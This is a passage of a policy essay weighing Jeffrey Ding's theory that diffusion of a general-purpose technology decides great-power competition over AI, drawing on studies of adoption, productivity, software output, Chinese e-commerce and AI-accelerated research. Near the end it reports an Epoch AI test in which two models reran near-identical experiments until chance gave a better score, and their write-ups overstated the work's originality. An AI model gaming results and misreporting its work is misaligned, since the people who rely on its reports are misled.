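Analysts disagree widely about who is ahead. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, and points to its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025) cites Ding's work but concludes that the adoption race is closer than many Americans believe. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, think China cannot lead because of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy AI widely at the same time.

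They can disagree this much because good figures on business use of AI are scarce. Ding would look at which industries are hiring AI engineers and how many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) organisations use, though he admits data on individual firms are hard to find.

The other available evidence on how much Chinese businesses use AI is indirect and inconclusive. Ding told UBS that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for subscriptions to language models, which he takes as a sign of weak demand. But many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so a firm can use one heavily without a subscription. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but many of those developers are outside China, so the total can overstate use within the country.

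Electricity may matter as much as skills, because every use of a model takes power. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, while American data centres face long waits to connect to the grid. Ding's theory gives most weight to engineers, but a power shortage could hold back even a country with plenty of them.

The United States probably still has the better starting position, because its firms are richer, further along with cloud computing and able to hire from more universities. But the evidence is old and doesn't justify Ding's confidence that a Chinese lead would be very surprising.

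### A Chinese model in an American firm

Culbreth (2026) notes in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that Americans who talk about AI diffusion often mean international diffusion, such as allies adopting American systems. Chinese models are now spreading to the United States too. Companies such as Alibaba publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download, adapt and run the models on their own computers. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that many American companies are privately uncomfortable about running Chinese models but use them because they cost about 5% as much as American ones.

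Chan warned the House committee that the United States is giving up an important channel for spreading AI abroad to China because it has few strong open models. He suggested that the government offer American laboratories financial or other incentives to develop open models alongside their closed ones.

In Ding's theory, the country that uses a technology well gets most of the benefit. If Qwen lets Airbnb answer its customers more cheaply, American productivity rises, as it did when American industry used chemistry learned from Germany. A leading-sector theorist would worry more, because American AI companies lose sales to a free product, though their Chinese competitors earn little from giving it away.

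The theory is less useful for judging dependence on foreign technology. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether reliance on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks. Downloaded models reduce this danger, since the Chinese government can't switch off a copy that runs on an American company's own machines. A company using a closed model has less protection, and Edelman heard European officials worry that Washington might cut off their access to American closed models. But even with a downloaded model, a firm that has built its work around Qwen depends on Alibaba for the next version and may not be able to detect hidden flaws in the current one. The deep adoption that makes a general-purpose technology valuable also makes a foreign supplier expensive to replace.

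### Does China need only a quarter?

David Kang attributes Japan's failure partly to its small population. China has four times as many people as the United States, so he argues that it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Kang also cites a figure from Ding's own book, that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from rising productivity. He thinks this gives China more potential to catch up than sceptics allow.

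Ding replies that power depends on both size and efficiency, because a large population also requires heavy spending on welfare and domestic security. He favours Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. If China had the same GDP as the United States but a quarter of the GDP per head, it would score a quarter of the American level. With its population unchanged, it would need twice the American GDP to match the American score, since its GDP per head would then be half the American level.

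Ding adds that Japan came closer than China has. At its peak, Japan had 71% of American GDP and 85% of American GDP per head, while China's GDP is now around 65% of America's. On Beckley's measure, Japan scored about 0.6 and China scores about 0.1.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures for Japan can't use the same prices. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's. If each person produced 85% as much as an American, Japan's GDP would be about 43% of America's, not 71%. The 71% presumably reflects the strong yen of the time. China's 65% is also at market exchange rates. Economists generally find that China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for China's lower prices. On that basis, China has passed Kang's mark and scores at least 0.25, while Japan's peak score falls to about 0.36. Ding is right that equal size alone would not be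 a power transition as his book defines it, but China may be about as close to one as Japan ever was.

### Engineers, students and chips

Ding wants more competent engineers, so he regards education policy as a form of industrial policy. He advised the Senate to support AI training in community colleges and to fund centres and advisers that help small businesses adopt AI. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he recommends more training sites and more partnerships between government and industry.

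He also wants the United States to stay open to foreign students, including Chinese ones. He told UBS that access to software engineers from around the world was one of America's decisive advantages over Japan in computing, and that current restrictions on international students could erode that advantage. Graylin points to DeepSeek, which he says could hire top Chinese graduates partly because the United States had made it so hard for them to come.

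Ding thinks American policymakers focus too much on stopping breakthroughs from leaking to China. Some secrets are still worth protecting, and Chan makes a reasonable case for export controls on advanced chips. Chan argues that American technology must not support the Chinese armed forces, and that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories by making it harder to train large models. Companies also need chips to run models, so a shortage slows adoption too, and someone who accepts Ding's theory could therefore also favour the controls.

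Chan also acknowledges that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips accounted for nearly 41%. Chan would keep the controls but put most of the effort into strengthening AI in the United States, including its energy supply and open models. Ding's theory supports this, since controls can give the United States more time but don't train engineers across the country.

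The sprint and marathon views also lead to different policies on regulation. People who see a sprint fear that safety rules will let China get ahead. Ding told the Senate that this argument is unsound, and he has since argued that a serious accident could destroy public trust and set adoption back by years, as happened with nuclear power.

### The missing politics

Daniel Drezner calls Ding's argument persuasive but "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates winners and losers, and Ding says little about how governments should deal with them. Drezner also argues that if power transitions begin decades before anyone can observe them, politicians have little reason to act, because the rewards will arrive long after they have left office.

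Ding concedes that the politics needs more study. He cites the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law to support the semiconductor industry, as evidence that governments can make long-term investments, provided that they fully implement them. He adds that leaders can at least learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students. He makes no apology for leaving the rest to policymakers, because he sees his job as explaining how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers.

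That is a fair defence of the book. It is less convincing for someone who also testifies to Congress and writes national strategies, because advice isn't much use if no government has a motive to follow it. The dispute over data centres illustrates Drezner's point. Edelman notes that AI polls badly with Americans and that many communities are trying to keep data centres out. More engineers won't resolve the conflict between the people who live beside a data centre, who put up with the construction and the demands on local power and water, and the firms all over the country that become more productive.

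## Is AI spreading slowly enough for the comparison with electricity to hold?

The comparison assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology, and Drezner doubts that anyone can know this in advance. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he imagines green technology ending up in wider use than AI. Green technology would probably need different institutions to spread than AI would, so a government that had followed Ding's advice on AI might have trained the wrong kind of engineers.

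Ding's reply in the roundtable relies on Petralia's patent scores. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, he described a similar measure for AI, the range of technical fields whose patents cite machine-learning patents, which he said is much wider than the range for biotechnology. He also offered a simpler test, by which AI is more general than electric cars because advances in AI will transform electric cars, but better electric cars do little for AI.

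These are sensible early signs, but they mostly show that inventors in many fields are interested in AI. Ding accepts that he could be wrong about AI, and he notes in his book that people once expected nanotechnology to be just as transformative.

By 2026 economists could look at AI's use directly. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI appears to have all three traits of a general-purpose technology. Drezner's objection has therefore lost much of its force for AI, though it still applies to future technologies. But a technology with all three traits can still spread quickly, and for the comparison with electricity to hold, AI also has to spread slowly.

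### Three speeds

People who disagree about whether AI is moving fast or slowly are often talking about different things. Ding's claim is about how fast production changes. Models can improve quickly, and millions of people can start using them, while firms keep producing much the same things in much the same way.

AI models are improving fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on an index that combines many tests, and beat the earlier trend. Stewart (2026), in the same newsletter, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Electricity and computers also improved for decades, so rapid improvement alone doesn't invalidate the comparison with electricity.

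People have also taken up AI quickly, since a chatbot needs no new wiring or machinery. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. Firms are further behind. Carollo and colleagues found that business adoption was growing rapidly but that most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

The effect on national productivity is small so far. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, sees signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". He makes this judgement in passing, since his simulation covers only the effects of data-centre spending and rising share prices. Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect is small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

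Furman explained the delay to a reporter for the Chinese news service Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). Most firms, he said, have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out what to do with it, which has raised their hours but not their output, so they are less productive for now. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and are gaining a lot. He expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Even that increase would make output per hour about 22% higher after 20 years than it would be at the slower rate.

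### More code, few more programs

Software is the best place to look for faster change, because programmers adopted generative AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing them with apparent non-users from the same year would have been less reliable, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

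The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that complete a task without supervision. Together they raised the number of commits, the batches of changes that programmers save, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions packaged for users, rose by only 30%. Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in each app's first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

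Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. Someone has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and manage the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. Suppose code and review start with equal weights, which are invented here for illustration. At that elasticity, the formula for finished work is:

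output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

This closely matches Ding's account of why electrification took so long. But the bottleneck may be easing. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, a third of the effect of all the tools combined, and the estimates suggest that agents also help with stages after coding. The study covers mostly public projects and leaves out large companies' internal software, where AI's effect could be larger or smaller. Other industries could also differ, since software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

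### When somebody else does the adapting

The strongest recent evidence of fast gains comes from small online shops in China. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a large e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the system could write listings and edit product pictures, and from July it could also suggest suppliers, help with customer service and compare a shop with its competitors. After a free month, it cost about $14 a month.

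The researchers matched sellers who adopted the system with similar sellers who didn't, and compared how their sales changed between October 2023 and July 2025. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders. The smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size, and adopters spent less staff time on each order.

Sellers who adopt AI may also be more ambitious in other ways, but Barwick and colleagues confirmed the result with a second statistical method designed to deal with this problem. They also found that AI expanded markets on the platform and didn't just move sales from one seller to another. But the records cover a single platform, so some of the new orders might otherwise have gone to shops elsewhere.

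The platform did the hard work for all the sellers, which matters for Ding's theory. It built the models, connected them to the sellers' data and fitted them into software the sellers already knew, so a shop with five employees needed no engineer. The gains appeared within about fifteen months of the launch.

It helped that online shops all write listings, answer customers and send parcels, and already used the same software. Hospitals and factories differ much more from one another. AI will probably spread faster where many firms share a platform than where each one has its own machines, rules and records.

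Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, come closest to Ding's view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly however good the models become. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They also warn against reading too much into the number of users. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, and daily use has grown a lot since, but trying AI is still different from depending on it.

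### Could agents do the engineers' work?

AI agents might do for very different firms what the platform did for its sellers. An agent may be able to write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and suggest how to reorganise the work, which would leave engineers less to do.

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is "sui generis" because its own self-replication could drive its spread. Ding doesn't address the question in his reply. He came closer to addressing it on The New Bazaar, where he said that adopting AI agents might be mostly "an effective communication exercise", and that the humanities could be useful for it. But he still expects that people will have to monitor AI systems and reorganise their work around them.

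Current agents can do a lot of skilled work, but not reliably enough to work unsupervised. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, so someone who knows the job still has to find what is missing or wrong. Epoch AI could also say precisely what it wanted, which many firms would find difficult.

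Better models may solve the reliability problem, but they are less likely to overcome the kind of resistance that radio met in the American navy. An AI agent can draft a plan to abolish a department, but its head can still block the plan. New firms have no such departments, and if they grow quickly enough, they could replace old firms without persuading anybody. This could make AI spread faster than electricity did, though customers, regulators and courts would still take time to adjust.

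Agents that replaced engineers would also make a country's diffusion capacity depend on having enough computing power to run them. The United States has a large advantage in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Ding's prediction of an American lead could then come true for reasons that have little to do with universities.

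### Could a lead compound?

The comparison could also fail if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing until a rival country can't make up for it by adopting AI more widely.

The best evidence of such an effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

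This is a serious finding, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from all developers.

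Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a company will probably have AI researchers better than the best human ones in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, the comparison with electricity may not hold, because AI would be able to do almost any office job long before most offices had adapted to its earlier versions.

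These forecasts add little evidence beyond METR's estimate, which was the biggest single reason for the change. The group's own model had given the present acceleration less than a 4% chance, even with its most aggressive settings, and the group doesn't yet know why the model was wrong. That is a reason to take fast progress more seriously, but also to be wary of precise dates from the same model.

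Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that suggests the opposite. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips but no internet access. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

Adjusted for the extra training time it needed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups exaggerated how original the work was. Two newer models, which had probably learned the human method in training, also failed to match it.

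This test covered one research problem, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. The result doesn't contradict METR, because AI can help human researchers a great deal before it can replace them. Anthropic's staff choose the problems and can throw away bad results. For now, the evidence suggests that research is getting faster, but not that it runs by itself.

A country with a compounding lead would also have to keep it. Rival laboratories can use AI to speed up their own research, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, perhaps along with the model. Ding also doubts that any country can keep a breakthrough to itself, although he draws much calmer conclusions.

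### Hacking doesn't need wide adoption

A single team with an unusually capable model could break into many computer systems even if no one else in its country used AI. This fits the military exception that Ding allowed in his Senate testimony.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws.

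A lead in frontier models doesn't last long. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best freely downloadable model is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. But half a year could be enough for a government to steal secrets or prepare an attack on a power grid, and the damage would outlast the lead. Defence depends much more on diffusion than attack does, because every hospital and electricity company has to install its own security fixes. A country can therefore lead in frontier models and still be very easy to attack.

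### How big would the lead have to be?

To compare the effects of capability and adoption, suppose a country's gain from AI equals the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Capability | Share using AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.2 | 20% | 0.24 |
| Country B | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |

Country A's models are 20% better than Country B's, but A gains less than half as much as B. If neither country's adoption changes, A overtakes B only once its models are more than 2.5 times as capable as B's. A could also overtake B by raising its adoption from 20% to about 42%, without improving its models.

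If A's advantage in capability grows by 10% a year, A needs eight years to pass B, but at 50% a year it needs only two. Ding's argument is strong at the slower rate, because B has time to build on its advantage, though at the faster rate the case for a sprint has some merit.

The formula treats a firm that has reorganised its work around AI the same as one that uses AI to tidy up emails. Capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether one real model is 2.5 times as good as another. Some jobs may be impossible for AI until it reaches a certain level and easy afterwards, which would favour the country with better models. The software study suggests instead that human bottlenecks limit the benefit of better models, in which case A would need an even larger lead. The formula also ignores the possibility that country B downloads A's models, and that a successful cyberattack could matter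 more than either country's total.

### What Ding and Dafoe have said since

On The New Bazaar in December 2024, Ding said AI would take "multiple decades" to have a major effect on the economy. He called the idea that AI could help build better AI reasonable, but expected the commercial use of AI to be messier. He also said people in national security had resisted his work because they expected a sudden take-off, with something like a hundred million AI programmers carrying out cyberattacks.

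Ding bases his predictions on earlier general-purpose technologies, while they base theirs on what is happening inside the leading laboratories. He didn't claim to have refuted them, and he wanted policymakers to hear both views. This is more modest than his confidence about the American lead over China would suggest. The evidence from inside the laboratories has become much stronger since he gave the interview.

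Dafoe now works at Google DeepMind, one of those laboratories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he wrote with twenty-nine others, considers it plausible that AI will automate research and development and set off a runaway cycle of faster progress. The paper offers this as an assumption for planning safety work, and with so many authors it is hard to know how likely Dafoe himself thinks it is. The claim is about how fast AI systems could improve, so he could accept it and still expect armies and factories to take decades to reorganise. But he could no longer be sure that this reorganisation would decide which country came out ahead.
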